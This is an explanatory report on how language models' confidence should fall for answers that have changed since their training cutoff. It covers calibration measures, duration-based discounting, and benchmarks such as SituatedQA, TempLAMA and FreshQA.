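# How confident language models are in answers that have changed since their training

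## Training cutoffs, outdated answers and what confidence means

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns its facts from text that ends on a certain date. People keep asking it questions for months or years afterwards, many of them about the present. For example, someone might ask for the capital of the United Kingdom and the name of its prime minister. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has reliable knowledge up to the end of May 2026, according to *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the instructions the company places before each conversation. On that date the answers were London and Keir Starmer. Starmer announced in June that he would resign (Lawless, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026), and Andy Burnham took over on 20 July (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister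 after meeting with King Charles*, 2026).

In December 2026 a model with that cutoff, answering from memory, will still be right about London. If it treats the other question the same way, it will write something like "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Keir Starmer", which was true for two years, and nothing in the sentence will show that it is out of date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports an actual error of this kind. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta whose training data end in September 2022, named Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Shapiro.

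Nobody can expect a model with a May 2026 cutoff to name Burnham as prime minister. But Britain had gone through six prime ministers since 2016 by then, so the model has reason to be less confident that Starmer is still prime minister than that London is still the capital. Researchers can measure whether models show this difference in confidence, but they first need to define "outdated" and "confidence".

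### Cutoff, query date and gap

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing, or almost nothing. The query date is when someone asks the question, and the gap is the time between the two dates. For Claude Opus 5 and a question on 5 December 2026, the gap is a little over six months. Models have a gap from their first day of use. The training data of an earlier model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, end in January 2026, and the company released the model on 9 June. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for the company's newest models, so their training data also end before Burnham replaced Starmer, though they may include the news that Starmer was leaving.

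An answer's duration is how long it stays true. For example, the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens has a duration of four years (Zhang and Choi, 2023, *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*). An answer is perishable if it is likely to stop being true within months or years, and stable otherwise. It is outdated if it was true at the training cutoff but is false at the query date. A model could in principle judge from memory alone that an answer is perishable, but not that it is outdated, because that depends on what happened after the cutoff.

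A model's cutoff is less precise than a single date suggests. Anthropic lists two dates for *Claude Fable 5.1*, a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. *Dated Data* (2024), a paper on how to find cutoffs from the outside, adds that a model's knowledge of a particular resource may stop earlier than the advertised date. In its example, a layperson wants tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model learned the 2022 tax code. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares three dates for each model: the one its developer publishes, the one the model gives, and one that researchers estimate by testing what it knows. A model's answer may therefore be outdated even if the fact changed shortly before the official cutoff.

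### Four kinds of error about the present

Outdated answers are easy to confuse with fabricated ones. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. That has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with what the model learned, so the paper does not count it as a hallucination. In a contrasting example, a model asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, invents praise for the shop's unique collection.

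Bang and colleagues name two much-cited surveys that treat factual errors of any origin as hallucinations, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the narrower sense. The distinction matters for confidence because a model that fabricates an answer lacks information, which might show up as uncertainty, whereas a model that gives an outdated answer has plenty of information, but all of it is old.

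Another error looks even more like an outdated answer but isn't one. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same Llama-2 model answered Tuchel. The correct answer was Luis Enrique, and Tuchel had already left the club before the model's training data ended in September 2022, so his name was wrong even then. Elbadry and colleagues call this error "stale recall" and call outdated answers, as defined here, "obsolete-current". These labels are easy to misread, since most people would call Starmer's name a stale answer too.

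Questions about wholly new events differ from questions whose answers have changed, because the model has no old answer to give. Zhang and Choi exclude questions about new events, giving as an example the price of Elon Musk's deal for Twitter, which did not exist before the deal. The system prompt of Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about another such event. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and on 1 July it restored access. Anthropic describes this in the prompt because the model's training data does not cover it. Without the notice, the model could respond that it has no information, invent something, or deny that any suspension took place.

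Evaluators have some reason to score these failures separately. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an assessment of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, separates "timeliness" from factual accuracy. Timeliness covers both whether an answer is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be stale. A chatbot can fail on the first and still pass on the second, which is the most one can ask of a model without access to the news.

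### Three ways to read confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from what it states, or from its willingness to answer at all.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Token probability is the probability it assigns to the tokens in its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. If a model gives "Keir" a probability of 0.64 and then "Starmer" a probability of 1, the score is √(0.64 × 1) = 0.8.

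Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words or as a number. Kim and Kang prompt the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses a prompt with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. A model's wording also counts when nobody has asked how confident it is. For example, "it is Starmer" expresses more confidence than "I believe it is Starmer".

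A model's willingness to answer shows in whether it abstains, meaning that it declines to give a definite answer or gives one only with a caveat that leaves the matter open. For questions about current officeholders, Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. A reply that does this names Starmer but still counts as abstention. If a model supplies a score with its answers, researchers can also abstain on its behalf by withholding every answer that scores below a threshold. Zhang and Choi choose the threshold so that the remaining answers reach a target accuracy at the training date, then check whether the same threshold still gives that accuracy at the later query date.

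These readings can disagree for fairly mundane reasons. Token probability depends on wording, since "Starmer" and "Sir Keir Starmer" split the probability between them, and on the text that comes before. Kim and Kang point out that the same answer can score differently after a bare question than after a prompt that also requests a confidence rating. Stated confidence is just more text. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to report confidence, explains that after the word "Confidence:" the model has a probability for each number from 0 to 100, and the user sees one of those numbers. That number need not match the token probability of the answer. As *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes, a model can spread its probability over many possible answers and still write that it is highly confident. A caveat may come straight from the developer's instructions.

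The token probability of "Keir Starmer" as the name of the UK prime minister mostly reflects how consistently the training text gave that answer, and two years of news coverage gave it very consistently. The chance that he is still in office six months later is a separate quantity. The possibility that he has left might lower the confidence the model states, lead it to add a caveat, or have no effect on any measure of its confidence.

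### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 80% confidence and five with 40%. At its training cutoff, four answers in the 80% group and two in the 40% group are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A year later, two of the four correct answers in the 80% group have gone out of date. The model is still 80% confident in all five answers in that group, but only two are now right. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the model lowers its confidence to 40%, either for the two outdated answers or for all its answers.

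| | At the cutoff | A year later | A year later, two perishable answers lowered | A year later, all answers lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 80% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | none given |
| Right at 40% | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 10 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by confidence, weighted by group size. A year after the cutoff, the firm group has a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.4, while the hesitant group has no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. Real confidence scores vary more, so grouping them requires a rule. Zhang and Choi split the ranked answers into ten groups of equal size, while Kim and Kang divide the confidence scale into ten bands of equal width.

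AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of another, here a right answer above a wrong one. Four right and six wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs, the wrong one does in another six, and the remaining twelve are ties, which count half. That gives (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.5, no better than guessing. Elbadry and colleagues also use AUROC for telling facts that have changed since training from facts that have not, so the meaning of a given figure depends on which two kinds it compares.

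Lowering confidence in the two time-sensitive answers improves both ECE and AUROC, but accuracy stays at four out of ten. The example is favorable to the model because both answers had in fact changed; in practice, some would still be true. Lowering confidence to 40% on every answer gives a perfect ECE, because four of the ten are right, but the model is then as confident about Starmer as about London. A model can therefore score well on ECE by hedging indiscriminately. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't detect confidence that is too high across the board.

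### What a model needs to discount an old answer

To be less sure of Starmer than of London for the right reason, a model needs four abilities:

1. recognise that the answer is perishable;
2. know its own training cutoff;
3. know the query date, or estimate it;
4. combine these into lower confidence.

Recognising that an answer is likely to change can take some knowledge of the particular case. Zhang and Choi note that, when asked which team LeBron James plays for, a system has to know that he is a basketball player and that basketball players often change teams every few years. The model also has to infer its cutoff from where its knowledge thins out, or read it in the developer's instructions, because the training text doesn't state when it ends. It cannot have learned the date of the query in training. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 states the cutoff and has a slot for the current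 date, but a researcher who sends the model only a question may supply neither.

Under Zhang and Choi's simplest rule, a model's confidence should fall when the time since its training cutoff is longer than the answer usually stays true. Combining these facts is a separate step from recalling them. If asked, a model might correctly state that British prime ministers have lately lasted about two years, that its training data end in May 2026 and that it is now December, but ignore all of this when answering the question about the prime minister.

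A model that fails at any one of the four abilities gives the same confident, outdated answer, that the prime minister is Keir Starmer. It may have treated the prime minister as no more likely to change than the capital, placed its training cutoff too late, answered as if no time had passed, or had all the facts but not used them. FreshQA and similar sets of questions about current facts can show that the answer is wrong, but the answer alone doesn't show which ability was missing. The remedies also differ, since putting today's date in the prompt helps a model that lacked the date but does little for one that doesn't use it. The later sections therefore test each ability separately.

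## How far confidence should fall as an answer ages

An answer about the present can be wrong because the model learned the wrong thing, or because it learned the right thing and the world has since changed. A model's confidence should be the chance that neither has happened:

confidence now = confidence at the training cutoff × probability that the answer still holds

The second factor is the probability that an answer that was right at the cutoff is still right at the query date. It equals one minus the answer's "temporal staleness", which *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines as the probability that such an answer is outdated by the query date.

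Computer scientists used this rule long before language models existed. *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) applies it to a factory robot that plans the loading of trucks. Most planning programs of the time assumed that a fact stays true until something makes it false, so they had to predict the particular event that would end it. Dean and Kanazawa give the counterexample of a commuter who leaves his newspaper on a train. He can be fairly sure that it won't be there on his next ride, though he has no idea what will remove it or when. They therefore gave each kind of fact a survivor function, the probability that it lasts at least a given time, and multiplied this by the probability that the fact was true to begin with. In one of their examples, the chance that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes. Similarly, a model can lower its confidence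 in an answer about Starmer as time passes after its cutoff, without predicting what will change the answer or when.

### Two answers with the same starting confidence

In the simplest survivor function, the risk of a change is the same at every moment. If an answer lasts D years on average and the gap is m years, the probability that it still holds is e^(−m/D). For example, if people stay in a post for two years on average, the probability that the same person is still there after a year and a half is e^(−0.75), or about 0.47. A model that was 95% sure of the holder at its cutoff should then have a confidence of 0.95 × 0.47, or about 0.45.

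Suppose a country moves its capital once every 300 years on average. The figure is invented, but any long interval gives nearly the same result. The probability that the capital is unchanged after a year and a half is 0.995, so a confidence of 0.95 falls only to 0.945.

| Average duration of the answer | At the cutoff | After 6 months | After 1.5 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
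| 10 years | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 300 years | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two-year row roughly fits recent British prime ministers. By this reckoning, a model with the cutoff of Claude Opus 5 that started out 95% sure that Starmer was prime minister should be about 74% sure that he still is in early December 2026. If answers last two years on average and the risk of change is constant, about half of them should have changed after 1.4 years, because a few long-lasting answers pull the average up.

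### The age of the answer at the cutoff

For many posts, how long the holder is likely to remain clearly depends on how long they have already served. If the risk of change were constant, the time an answer has left would not depend on how long it has already lasted, a property that Ord (2023) calls memoryless in *The Lindy Effect*. A model could then ignore whether the prime minister took office a month or a decade before the cutoff.

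Suppose two mayors have fixed four-year terms, and at the training cutoff one has served one year and the other three. A year and a half later, the first mayor is still mid-term, so the model's confidence should still be close to 0.95 unless mayors often die or resign in office. The second mayor's term ended six months ago. Confidence in that name should be zero if the law forbids a second term, and about 0.48 if mayors win re-election half the time. A model that assumed a constant risk of leaving office, with an average tenure of four years, would give 0.65 for both, which is too low for the first mayor and too high for the second.

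When an answer has no fixed term, having already lasted a long time can make it more likely to keep holding. Ord studies this tendency of long-lasting things to go on lasting, as when a book in print for three hundred years outlives one in print for three. He shows that it can occur even if nothing gets sturdier with time. If each answer has a constant but unknown risk of change, every year it survives is evidence that the risk is low. Ord finds that if nothing is known about the risk except an upper limit, the median time left equals the time elapsed in the long run. An answer that has held for t years then has a chance of about t/(t + m) of holding for another m. A year and a half after the cutoff, that chance is 0.5 for an answer that was 1.5 years old at the cutoff and 0.91 for one that was 15 years old. A confidence of 0.95 should therefore fall to 0.48 and 0.86 respectively.

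This reasoning matters less for a post with many past holders, because their record already shows how long people last in it. Ord makes the same point about human lifespans, where one more survivor adds little information to life tables already based on millions of people.

There is some evidence that older values tend to last longer. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, fitted survival curves to values that changed over time in 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 patient records. In every group of Wikipedia values, and in nine of the ten groups of medical values, a value became less likely to be replaced the longer it had stood. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, where the risk of replacement rose with time. The patient records came from a simulator, so the Wikipedia result is stronger evidence. But pooling answers with different constant risks would produce the same pattern,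 for the reason Ord gives. A model's confidence should therefore depend on when the present answer began and whether it has a scheduled end, as well as how long such answers usually last.

### A model that gets no date

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, and its token probabilities depend only on those parameters and the text it receives. If that text is just the question "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?", the probabilities are the same on the day of release and three years later. The wording of the reply may vary, because chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, but the model's confidence cannot change with the date. The simplest models in Zhang and Choi's *SituatedQA* (2021) received only the question, so they gave the same answer whatever date the evaluators had in mind.

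A model that doesn't know the date can therefore lower its confidence only for an assumed gap. Its best choice is the average of the correct confidences over the gaps at which people are likely to ask. Suppose questions arrive evenly over the three years after the cutoff. For the post with a two-year average, that average confidence is 0.95 × (1 − e^(−1.5))/1.5, or about 0.49. A model that always gave 0.49 would be calibrated over the three years overall, but far underconfident at the start, when the correct figure is 0.95, and far overconfident at the end, when it is 0.21.

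For the capital, the same average is 0.945. Without the date, a model can't be expected to have the right confidence in Starmer on a particular day, but it should still be less confident in Starmer than in London, unless it answers as if no time has passed. Models may come close to doing this, since van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimate that instruction-tuned models place the present within a year of their training cutoff.

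### Objections to the rule

A user who knows that models have cutoffs may only want the latest name the model learned, in which case 0.95 is the right confidence no matter when they ask. In their 2023 paper, Zhang and Choi instead count an answer as right only if it is true at the query date, which is surely what most people mean when they ask who "is" prime minister. A model can serve both kinds of user by dating its claim. It should be 95% confident that "as of May 2026, the prime minister was Keir Starmer" but only 74% confident that "the prime minister is Keir Starmer." The ambiguity is more of a problem for researchers, because a high token probability for "Starmer" after an undated question may be well calibrated as a report of the training data. A fair test should therefore specify the date each question refers to.

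An outdated answer can also become true again. Donald Trump left the US presidency in January 2021 and returned in January 2025, so the answer of a model trained only on text up to 2020 became correct again. Strictly, then, the second factor should be the probability that the answer is true at the query date, whether or not it was true all along. This changes little for posts with many possible holders, but it matters when only a few answers are possible. Suppose two parties alternate in government, with a constant risk of change and two years in power on average. After a year and a half, the party that governed at the cutoff is in power with a probability of ½(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.61. A model that was 95% sure of its answer at the cutoff should now be about 60% sure, rather than the 45% it would reach by ignoring returns to power. The 60% includes the small chance that the model was wrong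 at the cutoff and a change has made it right. Its confidence should never drop below one half, however much time has passed since the cutoff.

If a model's training data include an announced resignation or the result of an election, it should name the successor, and how far to lower confidence in the old answer for its age no longer matters. In other cases, the old answer often remains the best guess even after confidence in it has fallen below one half. At 0.45, the holder of the two-year post is still the most likely name unless a single rival has a probability above 0.45.

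Models of late 2025 also judged the reliability of their own forecasts poorly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. All five were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.12 and 0.40, and only one made better forecasts than always giving the average frequency of the outcome would. Newer models may do better, but a model that replaces an old name with its own forecast still has to work out how confident to be in the new one.

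### A test on answers that changed between 2018 and 2021

A direct way to test the rule is to ask a system questions from after the date its knowledge ends and check whether discounting its confidence brings that confidence closer to its accuracy. Zhang and Choi did this with questions from SituatedQA, a collection they had built two years earlier.

To make SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi took questions from four existing datasets, including one of real search queries, and had annotators mark those whose answers depend on the date. In some datasets, up to 30% did. Crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia as of February 2021 then wrote a short timeline for each date-dependent question in the search-query dataset, giving the current answer, the previous one and when each began and ended. A second worker checked the timelines for the evaluation questions. Many of the previous answers had lasted about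 a year, and others much longer.

The 2023 experiment uses 322 of these questions, and the answers to 157 of them changed between 2018 and 2021. If every answer had the same constant risk of changing, answers would last about four and a half years on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims that in time-sensitive domains more than half of the facts can go stale within months. The experiment's questions suggest caution about that claim, since half of their answers took about three years to change, even though the questions were chosen for having answers that change.

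Zhang and Choi tested two systems trained on the 2018 answers. T5, a language model from Google, answered from memory. DPR searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so it had no access to later facts either. To get confidence scores, the researchers trained a calibrator for each system. This small program estimates whether an answer is right, using features such as the question and the probability the system gave its answer.

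T5 got 36.0% of the questions right when scored against the 2018 answers but only 17.4% against the 2021 answers, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.13 to 0.26. DPR's accuracy fell from 37.9% to 17.1%, and its ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.43. The questions, systems and confidence scores were the same in both years, so calibration got worse only because the answers had gone out of date. Above a confidence threshold that gave 55% accuracy in 2018, only 27% of T5's answers and 22% of DPR's were right by 2021.

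#### Predicting how long an answer lasts

To apply the discount, Zhang and Choi needed a duration for each answer. They turned each question and answer into a statement, added "lasting" and two blanks, and trained BERT, an older language model, to estimate the duration from the blanks. For the calibration test, they used versions trained on examples from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended. One version predicts a single duration, and the other assigns probabilities to 13 classes of duration, from seconds to centuries.

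Zhang and Choi's discount follows the rule at the start of this section, except that it treats every answer as if it had begun at the cutoff. They multiply the system's confidence by the probability that the duration is at least as long as the gap. Their poster gives two examples of questions put in 2021 to a model from 2018. The model's confidence that the Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building is 90%. The predicted duration is about ten years, with a 5% chance of a change within three, so the confidence falls to 86%. The model's confidence that Pink sang the American anthem at the Super Bowl is 80%. That answer usually lasts a year and the chance of a change is 90%, so the confidence falls to 8%.

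These discounts don't assume constant risk. If the risk were constant and tallest-building records lasted ten years on average, the chance of a new tallest building within three years would be 26%, not the poster's 5%. The 5% makes sense only if such records tend to last close to ten years.

The predicted durations were rough. In the best case, 65% were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for always predicting the average. But the mean error was more than eight years, so some predictions must have been far off. The version that predicted a single duration had a slightly smaller mean error than the version with 13 classes, but it was less effective at discounting confidence. It could only leave confidence unchanged or set it to zero, while the version with 13 classes could lower it partway when the duration was uncertain.

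#### What the discount improved

The table compares the unadjusted confidence with three adjustments. The "duration discount" uses the predictor with 13 classes. The "uniform cut" lowers the confidence in every answer by the same amount, chosen so that the total confidence falls as much as under the duration discount. The "oracle" is a hypothetical adjustment that uses knowledge of which answers changed to set the confidence in those to zero.

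| | Unadjusted | Uniform cut | Duration discount | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, ECE | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
| T5, AUROC | 0.766 | 0.757 | 0.765 | 0.749 |
| DPR, ECE | 0.433 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| DPR, AUROC | 0.629 | 0.627 | 0.654 | 0.708 |

Zhang and Choi write that their approach can reduce ECE by 50 to 60%. By these figures, the duration discount roughly halved ECE, reducing it by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. The oracle's reductions, 56% and 60%, fit the claim better. In an appendix, they report another version of the discount that sets confidence to zero when the expected duration is shorter than the gap. This version reduced ECE by 59% for DPR but only 36% for T5, so the upper end of the claimed range depends on choosing a different method for each system.

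Much of the improvement also came from lowering confidence in every answer. The uniform cut, which ignores how likely each answer is to change, achieved 63% of the duration discount's improvement in ECE for T5 and 88% for DPR. But the size of that cut came from the duration predictor. In other settings, treating all facts alike can do harm. When Karhade used age to decide which facts a search system should return, a single rate of decay performed 18 times worse than ignoring age, because it ranks old facts lower even when they are still true, such as the result of a genetic test.

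AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With the discount, it hardly changed for T5, from 0.766 to 0.765, and rose for DPR from 0.629 to 0.654. Changes of this size are hard to interpret because T5 got only about 56 of the 322 questions right in 2021, and DPR about 55.

More surprisingly, the oracle lowered T5's AUROC to 0.749. Setting confidence in wrong answers to zero cannot lower AUROC, so T5 must have given the correct 2021 answer to some of the questions whose answers had changed. One likely reason is that its knowledge was newer than the cutoff used in the test. The Google researchers who built TempLAMA, a set of questions described below, note that T5 learned from web text collected in April 2019. Testing a discount therefore requires knowing how recent a model's knowledge is, because a cutoff set too early penalises up-to-date answers.

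For simplicity, Zhang and Choi did not account for when an answer became true, so their method can discount an old answer too little. Asked when a volcano last erupted in Iceland, the system answered 2010, and the duration predictor predicted that this answer would hold for about ten years. Because the gap was only three years, the discount left the confidence mostly intact. Counted from 2010, the ten years would have ended in 2020, before the query date, and a volcano did erupt in March 2021. The predictor also predicted that the number of episodes of the television series *Touching Evil* would change after a year, although the series had already ended.

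### Training on dated text

Zhang and Choi applied the discount from outside the system, after it had answered. A model might instead learn the discount from dated text. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues use Alaska to illustrate what the model should learn. In twenty years, the state's capital will probably be the same, but its governor is nearly impossible to predict, so a model should be more confident about the capital.

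To study facts that change over time, researchers built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements about matters such as a player's team or a city's head of government. Each statement is tied to a year from 2010 to 2020. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ...", the answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The researchers then continued training T5 on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They trained one model, Temporal, with the year in front of every text, as in "year: 2014", and another, Uniform, on the same articles without the year.

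The dates helped the model retain facts that had not changed. On statements about 2019 and 2020, Temporal scored 22.2 and Uniform scored 19.8 for word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. No model predicted any of the changes that took place after 2018.

Dhingra and colleagues took statements that a model had completed correctly for 2018 and changed the year in the prompt to each year from 2019 to 2029. All models gave the 2018 answer a lower probability as the year got later. In the Temporal model, the probability fell faster for statements with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for those with only one. This fits the rule, since an answer that has changed before is more likely to change again.

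For a second test, the researchers wrote 86 statements about the future, each with a city or country as its answer. Some answers change often, such as the host city of basketball's NBA All-Star Game. Others change rarely, such as the city where a company has its headquarters, or practically never, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. The researchers measured the entropy of each prediction, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one place and grows as it spreads the probability over more places. A version of T5 without the extra news training had the same low entropy for every kind of statement and every year. In both Uniform and Temporal, entropy rose with the year and was highest for the answers that change often. Temporal stayed about equally sure of the other answers until 2022, then grew less sure of them too, even though those that practically never change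 were no more likely to change in later years.

The order of the three groups is encouraging, but 86 hand-picked statements are a small sample. Dhingra and colleagues add that entropy reflects both uncertainty about change and the number of plausible answers. A model may also have low confidence in a perishable answer without accounting for possible change. If some of its training text gives LeBron James's team as the Cavaliers and some gives it as the Lakers, the model may divide its probability between them, which the researchers call averaging. Averaging lowers confidence in perishable answers from the first day, by an amount that depends on the mix of old articles and not on the gap. Lower confidence in perishable answers therefore doesn't show discounting unless averaging has been ruled out.

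### Tests on newer models

The studies of 2025 and 2026 examine parts of the rule on newer models, but do not repeat Zhang and Choi's comparison of confidence before and after answers changed. (Zhang and Choi did try GPT-4 in 2023, but counted how often it declined to answer.)

*Chronocept* (2025) replaces the single duration with a curve that shows how likely a statement is to be valid at each point in time. The curve can be asymmetric, so it can describe statements that become valid slowly and expire quickly, or the reverse. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) introduces 4,031 questions labeled by how often the answer changes and whether that rate depends on the circumstances. Language models did worse on questions with a variable rate and on those whose answers change more often. Variable rates are a problem for any discount, because a prime minister in the middle of a leadership contest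 is more likely to be replaced soon than the usual duration of two years suggests.

Other experiments show that models can use a year in the prompt. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on facts with a known period of validity and varied the date in the prompt. The models gave a fact the highest probability when the date was inside its period, and the probability fell gradually as the date moved away from it. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four open models with about 8 billion parameters each as they completed TempLAMA statements. They blocked parts of the models from accessing the year and found that, in the earlier layers, the year changes how the model represents the subject, so that "Cristiano Ronaldo" in 2020 is associated with Juventus. In later layers, the year also directly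 influences the choice of answer.

Niwa and colleagues' prompts covered the years 2010 to 2020, so their models had read about the changes in question. Choosing between two teams that a model has read about is easier than doubting that the last team it knows of is still the right answer. Elbadry and colleagues asked about years after the cutoff, using six models whose training data end between September 2022 and June 2024. They checked whether a model's uncertainty, measured from the spread of its token probabilities or from the variety of its answers when asked repeatedly, was higher for facts that had changed since training. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5, so there was almost no sign that the models were less sure of the answers that had changed. Even a model that lowered its confidence appropriately as answers aged might not score very high on this test,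 because all the facts concern heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, which can all change.

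## What FreshQA, RealTime QA and later question sets measure

The best-known tests of whether language models' knowledge is up to date measure how many answers are correct, but not how confident the model was in them. Two of these tests are FreshQA, which keeps its questions and updates the answers, and RealTime QA, which takes new questions from the news every week.

### FreshQA's four classes of question

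Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that researchers and freelancers wrote to resemble what people type into a search engine. It has four classes:

- **Never-changing:** the answer almost never changes, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- **Slow-changing:** the answer usually changes over several years, such as the number of vehicle models Tesla offers.
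- **Fast-changing:** the answer usually changes within a year, such as the latest winner of the board game prize Spiel des Jahres.
- **False-premise:** the question takes something untrue for granted, such as the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

Slow-changing and fast-changing answers are both perishable. The test portion has 500 questions, 125 from each class.

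Vu and colleagues gave each question a date for its next review and left out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week. They also expected questions to move between classes. In 2023, for example, a question about how long Elon Musk had been married to his current spouse had a false premise, but it would become fast-changing if he married again. *Search From the Start* (2026) tested models on the 21 April 2026 version of FreshQA.

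### Why a cautious reply loses credit

FreshQA grades each reply in two ways. Relaxed grading requires only the main answer to be correct, while strict grading also requires everything else in the reply to be correct and current. When two authors graded the same 100 answers, they agreed on 99% of the relaxed grades and 96% of the strict ones.

Both kinds of grading give credit only for a definite answer or a reply that makes the right answer obvious. A model therefore scores zero for responding that it cannot know the latest winner of a prize, even if that is the most accurate response it could give.

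Strict grading also penalises warnings about the training cutoff unless the answer can't change, in which case the reader doesn't need the warning. One model answered that the United Nations had 193 members as of September 2021. The number was still right in 2023, so the reply passed relaxed grading, but it failed strict grading because it didn't say whether the number was current. Another reply with the same warning named Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals. It passed strict grading because later events can't change who was first.

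In another example, a model replied that no cryptocurrency had a higher market value than Bitcoin as of September 2021, that rankings can change, and that the user should check a live source. An automatic grader applying the strict rules marked this wrong. Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to give much the same kind of reply about current officeholders.

The table shows the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly without web search on 26 April 2023. Codex is an OpenAI model for writing code, and Flan-PaLM is a Google model.

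| | Never-changing, relaxed / strict | Slow-changing, relaxed / strict | Fast-changing, relaxed / strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.0 / 64.3 | 35.2 / 4.0 | 14.4 / 12.0 |
| ChatGPT | 66.7 / 61.9 | 32.8 / 16.0 | 10.4 / 7.2 |
| Codex | 60.3 / 60.3 | 29.6 / 28.0 | 6.4 / 5.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 55.6 / 55.6 | 24.8 / 24.8 | 10.4 / 10.4 |

GPT-4 gave the most correct answers to slow-changing questions, 44 out of 125, but only five of them passed strict grading, which ranked it below models with fewer correct answers. Codex had 37 correct answers, and 35 passed. The main reason is likely that GPT-4 and ChatGPT often began with a warning about their knowledge cutoff, while Codex and Flan-PaLM gave short, direct answers. Invented details can also fail a reply under strict grading, but they probably explain little of GPT-4's 31-point drop, since its score on never-changing questions fell by less than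 five points.

Scores on the fast-changing questions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of these questions, and it would have scored the same if it had confidently given an outdated answer to each one it declined. Guessing can only raise a model's score, because an old answer is sometimes right again. Vu and colleagues give the example of the Emmy for best drama series. *Succession* was the most recent winner when they wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could be right without knowing about the later award.

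### Scores since 2023

Newer models do much better on FreshQA as a whole than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it answered 46.4% of all questions correctly under relaxed grading. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026), five later models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 56.4% without search and 72.6% with their own providers' search tools. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports 74.3% for Gemini 3 Pro without search.

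These overall scores combine all four classes, so they don't show how the models did on fast-changing questions. *Search From the Start* reports separate scores, but for models far too small to represent current chatbots. Its conventionally trained model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17.6% of the never-changing questions right, 6.1% of the slow-changing ones and 5.3% of the fast-changing ones.

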